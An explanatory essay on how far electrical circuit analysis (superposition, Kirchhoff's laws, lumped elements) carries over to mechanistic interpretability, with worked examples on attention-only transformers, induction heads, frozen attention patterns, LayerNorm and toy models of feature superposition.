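# Limits of the Electrical-Circuit Analogy for Neural Networks

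## What electrical circuit analysis assumes, and what "circuit" means in a neural network

An electrical circuit is a set of components, such as batteries, resistors and transistors, connected by wires. Engineers can usually predict how a circuit will behave from its diagram, a short law for each component and two general laws about currents and voltages. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an artificial neural network's internal parts produce its output. Since about 2020, researchers in this field have also used "circuit" to mean a group of connected units in a trained network that seems to carry out a recognisable task, such as detecting a curve in a photograph.

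Calling part of a neural network a "circuit" suggests that it can be analyzed like an electrical circuit, by measuring each part separately, describing what it does, and combining the results. This method mostly works for a simple radio. Whether it works for a neural network depends on which of the properties that make electrical circuits tractable also hold in the network. Electrical circuits themselves have those properties less often than people who make the comparison assume.

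### Components, wires and Kirchhoff's two laws

Electricity obeys Maxwell's equations, which describe fields spread through three-dimensional space. Instead of solving these equations for every wire in a radio, engineers use the lumped-element approximation. They treat each component as a point-like object with terminals and one law relating the voltage across it to the current through it, and they treat the wires as perfect conductors that have no effect of their own. The course slides *Lumped Approximation* conclude that a device's size, shape and orientation no longer matter under this approximation. Only the connections between devices matter, so a diagram is enough to describe the circuit.

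The approximation holds only when signals cross the circuit almost instantly compared with the time they take to change. For a hi-fi set, whose highest frequency is about 25 kilohertz, the slides put the limiting size at 12 kilometres. The limit is smaller at higher frequencies. Berggren (2023), in *6.200 Lecture Notes*, for an MIT course, considers a wire one metre long, which a field takes about 3 nanoseconds to cross, and puts the breakdown near 330 megahertz. The approximation can fail well before that point, because a few centimetres of careless wiring may act as an inductor, an element that produces a voltage whenever the current through it changes. Discrete components joined by ideal wires therefore describe the hardware accurately only within limits.

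Within those limits, circuits obey two laws that the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff stated in 1845. Under his current law, the currents flowing into any junction, or node, equal the currents flowing out. Under his voltage law, the voltage rises and drops around any closed loop cancel. Combined with the law of each component (for a resistor, Ohm's law, under which voltage equals current times resistance), these laws give a set of equations that fixes every voltage and current.

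The textbook chapter *Dynamic Equations and Their Solutions for Simple Circuits* opens by explaining that "circuit" can mean either the real thing on the laboratory bench or an abstract model of it. The word is also ambiguous in neural networks, where it may mean a structure in the network or a researcher's description of one.

### Linearity and the superposition theorem

A component is linear if any weighted sum of two current-voltage pairs that satisfy its law also satisfies that law. For example, doubling the current through an ideal resistor doubles the voltage across it. Ideal capacitors and inductors are also linear.

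A circuit that contains only linear components and independent sources obeys the superposition theorem. Any voltage or current in it equals the sum of the values that each source would produce with the others set to zero. Berggren (2023), in *6.200 Notes*, writes the rule as f(x₁, …, xₙ) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where the x's are the strengths of the sources and the a's are constants determined by the circuit's layout and resistances.

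Take a single node with three 1-ohm resistors attached. One leads to a 6-volt source, one to a 3-volt source and one to ground, which is zero volts by convention. If the node sits at v volts, the current law requires

(6 − v) + (3 − v) + (0 − v) = 0,

so v = 3. Now solve it one source at a time. With the 3-volt source set to zero, the equation becomes (6 − v) + (0 − v) + (0 − v) = 0 and the node sits at 2 volts. With only the 3-volt source, it sits at 1 volt. Two plus one is three, and an engineer can state without ambiguity how much of the node's voltage each source supplies.

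Linear circuits can be simplified further using Thévenin's theorem. Any network of sources and linear resistors, however large, behaves at two terminals like a single voltage source in series with a single resistor. In the example, the equivalent between the node and ground is a 3-volt source in series with a third of an ohm. If another 1-ohm resistor is connected from the node to ground, the voltage across it is 2.25 volts in both the original circuit and the equivalent. The source voltage and resistance are enough to calculate how the network behaves when something is connected to those terminals, but not to work out what is inside it, because infinitely many networks have the same equivalent.

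Even here, only some quantities add, and power is not one of them. The power that the ground resistor turns into heat is the square of its voltage divided by its resistance. This is 4 watts with the 6-volt source alone, 1 watt with the 3-volt source alone, and 9 watts with both. Berggren cautions students about this. Power is voltage times current, so with both sources on, it includes cross terms that depend on both.

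### A threshold ends the adding

We can attach a buffer to the node, which is an amplifier that draws no current from it and so doesn't change the node's voltage. This buffer outputs the node's voltage minus 1.5 volts, or zero when the node is below 1.5 volts.

| Sources on | Voltage at the node | Output of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 V only | 2 V | 0.5 V |
| 3 V only | 1 V | 0 V |
| Both | 3 V | 1.5 V |

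The buffer's outputs with each source acting alone sum to 0.5 volts, but its output with the sources acting together is 1.5 volts. The voltage at the node is still the sum of the sources' separate contributions, but the buffer's output is not, so there is no longer a single answer to how much of the 1.5 volts comes from the 3-volt source.

This buffer is also a neuron in the sense used for artificial neural networks. Such a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) to the total. The simplest common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With source voltages V₁ and V₂, the buffer outputs max(0, V₁/3 + V₂/3 − 1.5), so it is a ReLU neuron with two weights of 1/3 and a bias of −1.5.

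Electrical circuits can be nonlinear. An ideal diode passes current in one direction and blocks it in the other, and its law has the same kind of kink as ReLU. Transistors are nonlinear too, and computers depend on this. An AND gate, for example, must output zero when only one input is on and a nonzero value when both are. A linear circuit can't do this, because its response to both inputs is the sum of its responses to each, which would be zero. With its threshold raised to 2.5 volts, the buffer works as an AND gate, since it outputs 0 for each input alone and 0.5 for both together.

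*Dynamic Equations and Their Solutions for Simple Circuits* states that few general principles exist for nonlinear circuits and that each new circuit is likely to pose a new problem. Designers therefore often confine the nonlinear parts to isolated places and connect them through linear systems. Where they cannot, as in some high-speed chips, they may have to use numerical simulation. They can also use small-signal analysis, which replaces a nonlinear part with a linear one that matches it near a given operating state.

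A ReLU network has the layout that the textbook recommends, with linear weighted sums between isolated nonlinear points, but it has one of those points at every neuron. For any fixed pattern of neurons above and below threshold, the network reduces to weighted sums and constants. A large enough change in the input changes the pattern, and therefore the sums. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns, and modern networks have millions of neurons.

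### Local laws and distant effects

Electrical circuits obey local laws, meaning that each part's behaviour depends only on what directly touches it. But changing one part can still affect parts anywhere in the circuit. People sometimes describe circuits as local, which conflates local laws with local effects, where changing a part changes only what is near it.

With everything connected, 3 amperes flow from the 6-volt source through the node to ground. The resistor leading to the 3-volt source carries no current, because both of its ends are at 3 volts. Cutting the resistor to ground raises the node to 4.5 volts, and 1.5 amperes then flow from the 6-volt source through the node and into the 3-volt source. The resistor that carried no current now carries 1.5 amperes, even though it hasn't changed and still follows Ohm's law. The buffer's output doubles to 3 volts. The two sources' contributions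 to the node's voltage also change, from 2 and 1 volts to 3 and 1.5, because the a's in the superposition formula depend on the whole layout.

Kirchhoff's laws, unlike additivity, hold even when a circuit's components are nonlinear. An engineer can therefore still write the equations for a nonlinear circuit one component at a time, but can't solve them by working out the effect of each source separately and adding the results.

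Berggren shows that circuit theory also describes heat flow, with temperature difference in place of voltage and power in place of current, and that the systems it suits generally have a quantity like voltage, with one definite value at each point, and a conserved quantity like charge. Strictly, only the mathematics has to match. A neural network has no equivalent of charge. A neuron's output goes in full to every neuron that takes it as input, so adding a recipient does not reduce what the others receive. Kirchhoff's current law therefore has no counterpart. Connections also run one way, as if each contained a buffer, so removing a neuron leaves everything before it unchanged but may alter everything after it. The locality that remains is that a neuron's output depends only on its own inputs, weights and bias.

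### The parts of a transformer

Most current work on circuits is about transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the standard account of what happens to these vectors.

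Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to mix in "value" vectors from the other positions. The MLP contains the neurons and processes each position separately. One matrix of weights produces the neurons' inputs, the activation function transforms each one, and a second matrix converts the neurons' outputs back into a vector of the original size.

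Attention heads and MLP layers each add their output to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the original token's vector plus everything the attention heads and MLP layers have added so far. This sum is exact, and it closely resembles the node in the example. But what a later component adds depends nonlinearly on what earlier ones added, so removing one term from the sum generally changes others.

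A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which are the neurons' output values. If the direction gives a weight of 0.6 to one neuron and 0.8 to another, the strength of the feature is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. A feature corresponds to a single neuron when that neuron has all the weight. Many experiments support the assumption for particular features, but Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples and treat it as an approximation that is useful in some settings.

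Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by replacing its output, letting the rest of the computation run, and measuring how much the final output changes. Ablation removes the part's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average value. Patching substitutes the output the part produced on another input.

Setting sources to zero one at a time, as the superposition theorem prescribes, is ablation. The theorem fails for the buffer, so the effects of these ablations don't add up to its output. Ablating the 6-volt source reduces the output from 1.5 to 0, an effect of 1.5. Ablating only the 3-volt source reduces it to 0.5, an effect of 1. The two effects total 2.5, more than the whole output. If the 6-volt source is already off, ablating the 3-volt source has no effect. In a nonlinear system, an ablation measures a part's effect in a given context, which need not be a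 share of the output.

### Where the word came from

The current usage took shape in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It defines a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. The circuits in the essay often have fewer than a dozen features.

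One of their examples is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. These neurons get their input mainly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The connection from one early detector to one later detector is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When the two detectors prefer similar orientations, the grid has strong positive weights laid out along a curve, so the later neuron responds when small pieces of curve line up along it. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The team tested this account by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

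That is good evidence that the weights mean something, but two caveats matter for the comparison with electronics. The detectors also have many smaller connections, and the team did not understand all of them. For many of the neurons in the essay, the published weights also come from multiplying two successive steps in the network together as if both were linear. Olah and colleagues note that this ignores a ReLU between them.

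The essay took its model from biology rather than electronics. It begins with the microscope and the discovery of cells, and it models its three claims about networks on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839 (the last of which, the team notes, turned out to be badly wrong). The team asks what would happen if researchers took an approach inspired by neuroscience or cell biology, and calls its project a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". Several of its tests for what a neuron detects come from visual neuroscience. The team calls patterns that recur across circuits "circuit motifs", a term from systems biology for recurring patterns in networks of genes and of living nerve cells. The essay's closest link to electronics is a remark that some circuits implement simple logic (AND, OR and XOR) over visual features, but linearity doesn't help in analyzing electronic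 logic circuits.

Olah's later *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpreting a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's parameters as the program and its architecture as the machine that runs it. So the electrical reading comes from the word "circuit", and it would be unfair to treat that reading's failures as refutations of what these researchers set out to claim. It is still a natural reading for anyone who has seen a wiring diagram, and it creates expectations about taking a system apart that a biological reading does not.

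The definition has loosened since 2020. Barez and colleagues allow a circuit's nodes to be features or whole components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability across a set of test inputs, while others trace the computation behind the answer to a single input. Unlike a resistor's resistance, the strength of a connection in a single-input diagram may change with the next input.

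"Superposition" also causes confusion because it has different meanings in the two fields. In electrical engineering, it means that responses to separate sources add (signal superposition), which makes their contributions easy to separate. In interpretability, it usually means feature superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is one of the main reasons researchers give for finding contributions hard to separate in neural networks.

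With the terms sorted out, the comparison comes down to four properties:

1. Linearity: each part responds in proportion to its input. Resistors do; diodes and ReLU neurons do not.
2. Signals that add: the contributions of several sources to one point can be worked out separately and summed. Linearity guarantees this. Without it a weaker version can survive, in which outputs sum where they meet although the parts that produce them are nonlinear and affect one another.
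3. Local laws: a part's behaviour depends only on what directly touches it, however far the effects of changing it may spread.
4. Discrete components with one job each: the system comes in separate parts, and each part has a single function. The lumped-element approximation supplies only half of this, since it gives every component one law and leaves its job to the designer. The resistor to ground in the example has one law, and it helps to set the contributions of both sources at once.

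## A two-layer attention-only transformer: signals that add

A small transformer with no neurons comes closest to a linear circuit among the trained networks that researchers have analyzed. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers with zero, one and two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. The team left out MLPs partly because it had made little progress in understanding them. The small models therefore resemble linear circuits partly because of what the team left out.

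### Reading from and writing to a running sum

A two-layer attention-only transformer first multiplies each token by an embedding matrix, E, to get a vector, typically of 768 numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each head "reads" the stream by multiplying it by the head's input matrices, and "writes" to it by multiplying the head's result by an output matrix and adding the product to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, U, converts the stream into logits, which are scores for each token in the vocabulary. A higher score makes a token a more probable continuation.

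Attention heads in the same layer work independently, and their outputs add exactly, though standard code obscures this. The code stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and summing the products gives the same numbers.

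Reading and writing are both matrix multiplications, so the connection between an earlier component and a later one is a single matrix, the product of the matrix that writes and the matrix that reads. The team called the entries of this product virtual weights. In a stream with only two dimensions, suppose an early head writes along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A later head that reads along (1, 0) picks up 0.6 of whatever the early head wrote. One that reads along (0.8, −0.6) picks up 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, so it has no connection to the early head even though both use the same two dimensions. Virtual weights can link components many layers apart and, like a resistance, don't change with the input.

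### Where a head attends and what it copies

A head has four matrices. Q, K and V turn a stream vector x into a query, a key and a value, and O is the output matrix. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j:

score(i, j) = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ

A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The resulting table of weights, A, is the head's attention pattern. The head then adds to the stream at position i

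Σⱼ A(i, j) · OV xⱼ

Q and K affect the result only through their product, and so do O and V. Elhage and colleagues called these two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head takes information from, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from a position it attends to.

### Expanding the output into paths

A model with no attention layers computes U E t, where t is the current token. It can only predict the next token from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one layer of heads gives

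logits at position i = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · U OₕVₕ E tⱼ

Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The first follows the residual stream directly, and each of the others passes through one head. The team called this rewriting path expansion. For each head, U OV E is a fixed table of how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of every other token. A second table, EᵀQᵀK E, shows how strongly each token attends to every other token.

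The two tables let the team read behaviour directly from the weights. A head in a one-layer model can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But one table relates "keep" only to "in" and "at", and the other relates it only to "mind" and "bay". A head that does both must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team often found unwanted combinations like these in the weights.

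The model was still hard to understand as a whole, even though its signals add. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. The team compared its understanding to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, who knows exactly how the algorithm works but cannot keep all of it in mind.

With two layers, the paths multiply out like the terms in (1 + b)(1 + a) = 1 + a + b + ba. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a head in each layer, or 169 in all. A path through two heads behaves like an extra head, with its own attention pattern (the product of the two patterns) and its own OV matrix (the product of the two OV matrices). The team called these virtual attention heads. To measure their importance, it recorded the model's attention patterns, then reran the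 model with those patterns fixed and limited how many heads a signal could pass through. In the two-layer model it studied, the virtual heads made little difference to the quality of the predictions.

### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

The first layer affects the second mainly by changing where its heads attend. An earlier head can supply what a later head copies, but it can also change the later head's queries or keys, which determine where that head attends. The team found that induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, formed this way in its two-layer model.

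Take the text "Ada Byron met Ada", and suppose that each word is one token. The model predicts "Byron" in three steps:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of "Byron" now also carries the information that the previous token was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Ada" forms a query from "Ada". Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Byron".
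3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Byron", which raises the logit for "Byron" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because "Byron" and the second "Ada" share no information at the start. Two layers with one head each are enough, and the model trained for that paper had this design, with no MLPs.

Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism in the weights. Multiplying the previous-token head's OV matrix into the induction head's QK matrix gives a table of virtual weights between tokens. If the account is right, each token should mostly match itself, so the large positive entries should lie on the table's diagonal. They tested this using the table's eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means the table maps some combination of tokens to a positive multiple of itself. The induction heads had strongly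 positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They also fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence, even though ordinary language statistics couldn't help there.

These tests support the mechanism well, but the first description of the model was too simple. The team later found a bug in the code that measured how strongly heads connect. The faulty measure happened to respond mostly to the kind of connection that induction heads need. After fixing the bug, they found that two of the induction heads also read from another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

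In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah, one of the team, restated the mechanism in terms of features, which the team could not extract in 2021. If X is a feature of a token, a previous-token head turns X into prev(X), meaning "the previous token had X". An induction head matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key. If the token at the matched position has a feature Y, the head's OV circuit turns Y into say(Y), which promotes an output with that feature. The columns of E and the rows of U had been rough stand-ins for the simplest of these features, and a table that pairs each feature with its counterpart tends to have positive eigenvalues. The note explains why the 2021 test worked, but contains no new experiments.

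Later work found the same structure in other models. In the small model trained for *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the loss fell sharply at about step 200, when the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs but follows the same principle.

### The sum holds while attention patterns are fixed

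Every path through a head includes that head's attention pattern, which depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second uses the recorded patterns whatever the tokens are. The superposition theorem applies exactly only in the second run, where the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, with scores of 1 and 0. Softmax gives attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the OV circuit copies a value of 10 from the first position and 0 from the second, the head outputs 7.31. If every vector in the residual stream doubles, the query and the key both double, so the scores quadruple to 4 and 0 and the attention weights become 0.982 and 0.018. The value at the first position also doubles, to 20, so the head outputs 19.64. A linear system would output 14.62,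 twice the original output, as would the head if its attention pattern were frozen.

This matters most for the mechanism that the path expansion helped reveal. In "Ada Byron met Ada", suppose the induction head's score is 4 for "Byron" and 0 for the other three positions, and that full attention to "Byron" would add 10 to its logit. The head gives "Byron" a weight of 0.948 and adds about 9.5. Without the previous-token head, nothing matches, so all four scores are 0 and the induction head adds only 2.5. But if the attention patterns stay frozen, removing the previous-token head still leaves the induction head adding about 9.5, assuming it copies none of what the previous-token head wrote. The frozen sum therefore doesn't show that the prediction depends on the previous-token head.

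The previous-token head does appear in a separate expansion of the attention scores, in which each score before softmax is a sum over pairs of paths, one leading to the query and one to the key. The computations before and after the softmax can each be written as a sum, but the two can't be combined into a single sum.

Freezing attention also differs from the small-signal analysis engineers use for nonlinear circuits, which includes how each part responds to a small change. The frozen model reproduces the output exactly on the input that supplied its attention patterns, but because those patterns stay fixed, it can be wrong about the effect of even a slight change to that input. Researchers accept this limit when they fix attention patterns to draw attribution graphs.

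The softmax nonlinearity is also useful. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with three heads can represent a predictor that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the last k tokens. The proof multiplies the second layer's attention scores by a constant. As the constant grows, softmax suppresses everything except the best match more completely, and the layer approaches an exact lookup. A weighted sum with fixed weights could not suppress the other matches in this way.

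### Layer normalisation and neurons

The path expansion also leaves out layer normalisation, although the models in the 2021 paper use it. Each time a layer reads from the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average from every entry and divides by the standard deviation of the entries, which brings all vectors to a standard size. The subtraction is linear, but the division is nonlinear because the divisor depends on everything in the sum. With layer normalisation, doubling the stream would not change what the head reads, so the head in the example would output 7.31 again.

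As with attention, researchers can restore additivity by recording the divisor and treating it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. For each attention head, they calculated its direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the divisor held constant. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recalculated the divisor and measured the actual change in the logit. On average, the two numbers differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. So although the final stream is an exact sum, a head's calculated contribution to the logit can be badly wrong one step later.

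The team then replaced every divisor in the GPT-2 models with a constant and retrained them briefly. The error fell to zero, as the algebra requires, and the models' predictions became only slightly worse. The models were still nonlinear, however. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which, much like small-signal analysis, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching. Its estimates were no more accurate without layer normalisation, and the team suspected that the transformer's other nonlinearities were the cause.

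Softmax is one of these, and the neurons in MLP layers are another. In a one-layer model with an MLP, path expansion still describes the total input to each neuron, and each neuron's output still affects the logits linearly. But each neuron applies an activation function to its input. In the models Elhage and colleagues had in mind, this function is GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and they concluded they could not multiply through it as they had through attention. They would need to work out what individual neurons represent, which they had managed for only a few. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads also exchange information with MLPs, so the team expected its method to explain less than the remaining third.

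### The residual stream compared with a wire

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing and every layer communicates through it. It resembles an electrical wire, or a bus, which is a set of wires that several devices share.

Connecting a new device to a wire usually changes the wire's voltage, as the extra resistor did when it lowered the node's voltage. A layer can read from the residual stream without changing it, so no conservation law limits how many layers can read the same information. The information stays in the stream until a component cancels it by writing its negative. The team saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, freeing space for later layers.

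Some recent models come slightly closer to having a conservation law. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the single residual stream with several parallel streams that mix at every layer. They constrained the mixing to preserve the average across the streams, and call this a "conservation mechanism". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the design in the company's V4 models. The constraint covers only the mixing, so layers still add their outputs afterwards, and reading from the streams still removes nothing from them.

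The mixing in this design depends partly on the input, so researchers have one more thing to freeze. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four such streams and held the mixing fixed while they set pairs of streams to zero and then restored one of the pair. For one pair, restoring one stream undid 81% of the damage on average, and restoring the other instead undid 75%. These figures total more than 100%, so they can't be separate shares of what the pair contributes.

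Every later layer can read the whole stream, but only as a total. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 cannot read layer 3's output separately, and can recover it only if the information has survived everything the layers in between added. One alternative, called attention residuals, keeps each earlier output separate and gives each layer a softmax-weighted mixture of them. Kimi (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses this method. In such a model, the step that combines the layers' outputs is a fixed weighted sum only while these additional attention weights are frozen.

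A wire carries one voltage, whereas the residual stream carries a vector with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates need not carry separate signals as wires in a bundle would. Components can keep their signals separate by using perpendicular directions, as the two heads in the (0.6, 0.8) example did, but there are only as many of these directions as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by the team's count, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The neurons' outputs still add exactly, but they cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

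## Five features in two dimensions: two meanings of superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested when a small network learns feature superposition, which means storing features in overlapping directions. Other researchers had already suggested that networks do this, but the team knew of no clear demonstration.

### The set-up

The team invented the features, so it could check exactly what the network stored. Each input x is a list of numbers with one entry per feature. An entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

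h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. The first step scales each active feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results. The second step takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the weighted error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, sets how much an error on that feature costs.

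For a baseline, the team trained the same network without the ReLU. However sparse the features are, this linear network gives one dimension to each of the most important features and ignores the rest. Elhage and colleagues explain why with an approximate formula for its loss:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes overlap. With five equally important features in two dimensions, keeping two at right angles and dropping three gives a total of 3. Spacing all five evenly around a circle reduces the first term to zero but raises the second to 7.5.

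With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. The team trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network again kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

### A pentagon worked by hand

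This example uses five vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and all other pairs have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. Every bias is −0.309.

If feature 1 alone is active, with a value of 1, then h = W₁. Its dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The bias lowers each by 0.309, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. Only output 1 is still above zero, at 0.691, so the network identifies the right feature but underestimates its value. Trained networks largely correct for this by lengthening the vectors.

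| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 0.691 | 0 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 together | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active together, output 1 receives 1 from its own feature, −0.809 from feature 3 and −0.309 from the bias. The total is −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero. The same happens to output 3. Output 2 receives 0.309 from each active feature, and the bias cancels only one of these contributions. The network therefore outputs zero for both active features and 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent.

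Neighbouring features do better: features 1 and 2 together return exactly 1 each, though adding their separate responses would again give a different result, 0.691 each. Five of the ten possible pairs come out right, but the responses don't add for any of the ten.

Signal superposition holds for h, which is exactly W₁ + W₃ when features 1 and 3 are active, but it fails at the ReLU. Without the ReLU and the bias, the outputs would add, but feature 1 alone would produce false signals of 0.309 and −0.809 at the other four outputs. Feature superposition works here only because the nonlinearity filters out this interference, and the same nonlinearity stops the responses from adding.

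A better filter could not fix the clash between features 1 and 3. W₁ + W₃ equals 0.618 × W₂, so when both features have a value of 1, h is the same vector that feature 2 would produce alone at a value of 0.618. No later layer could distinguish these two inputs using only h. The network's output fits the input with fewer active features, which is the more likely one when features are sparse.

### Why sparsity makes clashes rare

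Suppose each of the five features is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others. Then 33% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 8% have two or more. If each feature is active on only 1% of inputs, these figures fall to 4.8% and 0.1%. Inputs with one active feature therefore outnumber those with two or more by about four to one at the 10% rate and 49 to one at the 1% rate.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example in which the trade-off is easy to calculate. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so h is the first minus the second. One ReLU recovers the first feature from positive values of h, and another recovers the second from negative values. Both outputs are exact unless both features are active, in which case the features cancel and both outputs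 are 0. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only one feature and always estimating the other as 0 gives an expected squared error of p. At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error fiftyfold.

But sparsity alone isn't enough to recover the features. In the same example, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are, whereas the ReLU readout approaches perfect accuracy as they become rarer.

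Real features are not independent. Elhage and colleagues found that, when there was room, their toy networks usually gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together. Features that rarely occurred together were more likely to interfere with each other.

### Sharing a wire

Engineers also send several signals through one wire. Suppose one sender transmits a number a as (a, a) over two time steps, while another transmits b as (b, −b). The wire carries a + b and then a − b. Half the sum of the two readings is a, and half their difference is b. This works because signals on the wire add and the two codes, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular. This method needs as many time steps as there are signals.

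With fewer time steps than signals, the codes must overlap. A receiver can still recover the signals if few are active at once, an approach called compressed sensing. The number of measurements it needs depends heavily on the decoding method. Shi and colleagues explain that for a fixed linear readout that works for every combination of k active signals, this number grows almost as the square of k. For a nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation, it is roughly proportional to k, given a suitable code.

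Engineers design both ends of these schemes, so the receiver has the code. In a network, training adjusts the later weights to suit the directions that earlier layers use. A researcher who examines the network afterwards has to estimate those directions from its activations or weights. This is harder than decoding with a known code, and a set of directions can reconstruct the activations accurately without being the set the network uses.

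### Decomposability and polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues arranged four properties of a network's representations in order of increasing strictness:

1. Decomposability: activations break down into features, and what each feature means does not depend on the values of the others.
2. Linearity: each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, scaled by their values.
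3. Non-superposition: the matrix WᵀW is invertible, which requires at least as many dimensions as features.
4. Basis alignment: each feature's direction coincides with a single neuron.

The team expected the first two to be widespread and the last two to hold only sometimes. Linearity here is weaker than in an electrical circuit because it applies only to the step from features to activations. The features themselves are almost always nonlinear functions of the input.

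The pentagon has the first two properties but not the third. Each direction keeps its meaning whichever other features are active, but a signal at output 2 may come from feature 2 or from features 1 and 3 together. So a representation can be decomposable in the team's sense even when nobody can read its features independently.

The fourth property concerns neurons, and its absence can produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Polysemanticity and feature superposition can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Suppose two features have one neuron each, along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so a linear readout separates them exactly. Polysemantic neurons can also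 arise by chance from a network's random starting weights, even when it has enough neurons for every feature. Conversely, the residual stream has no neurons but can still hold features in superposition.

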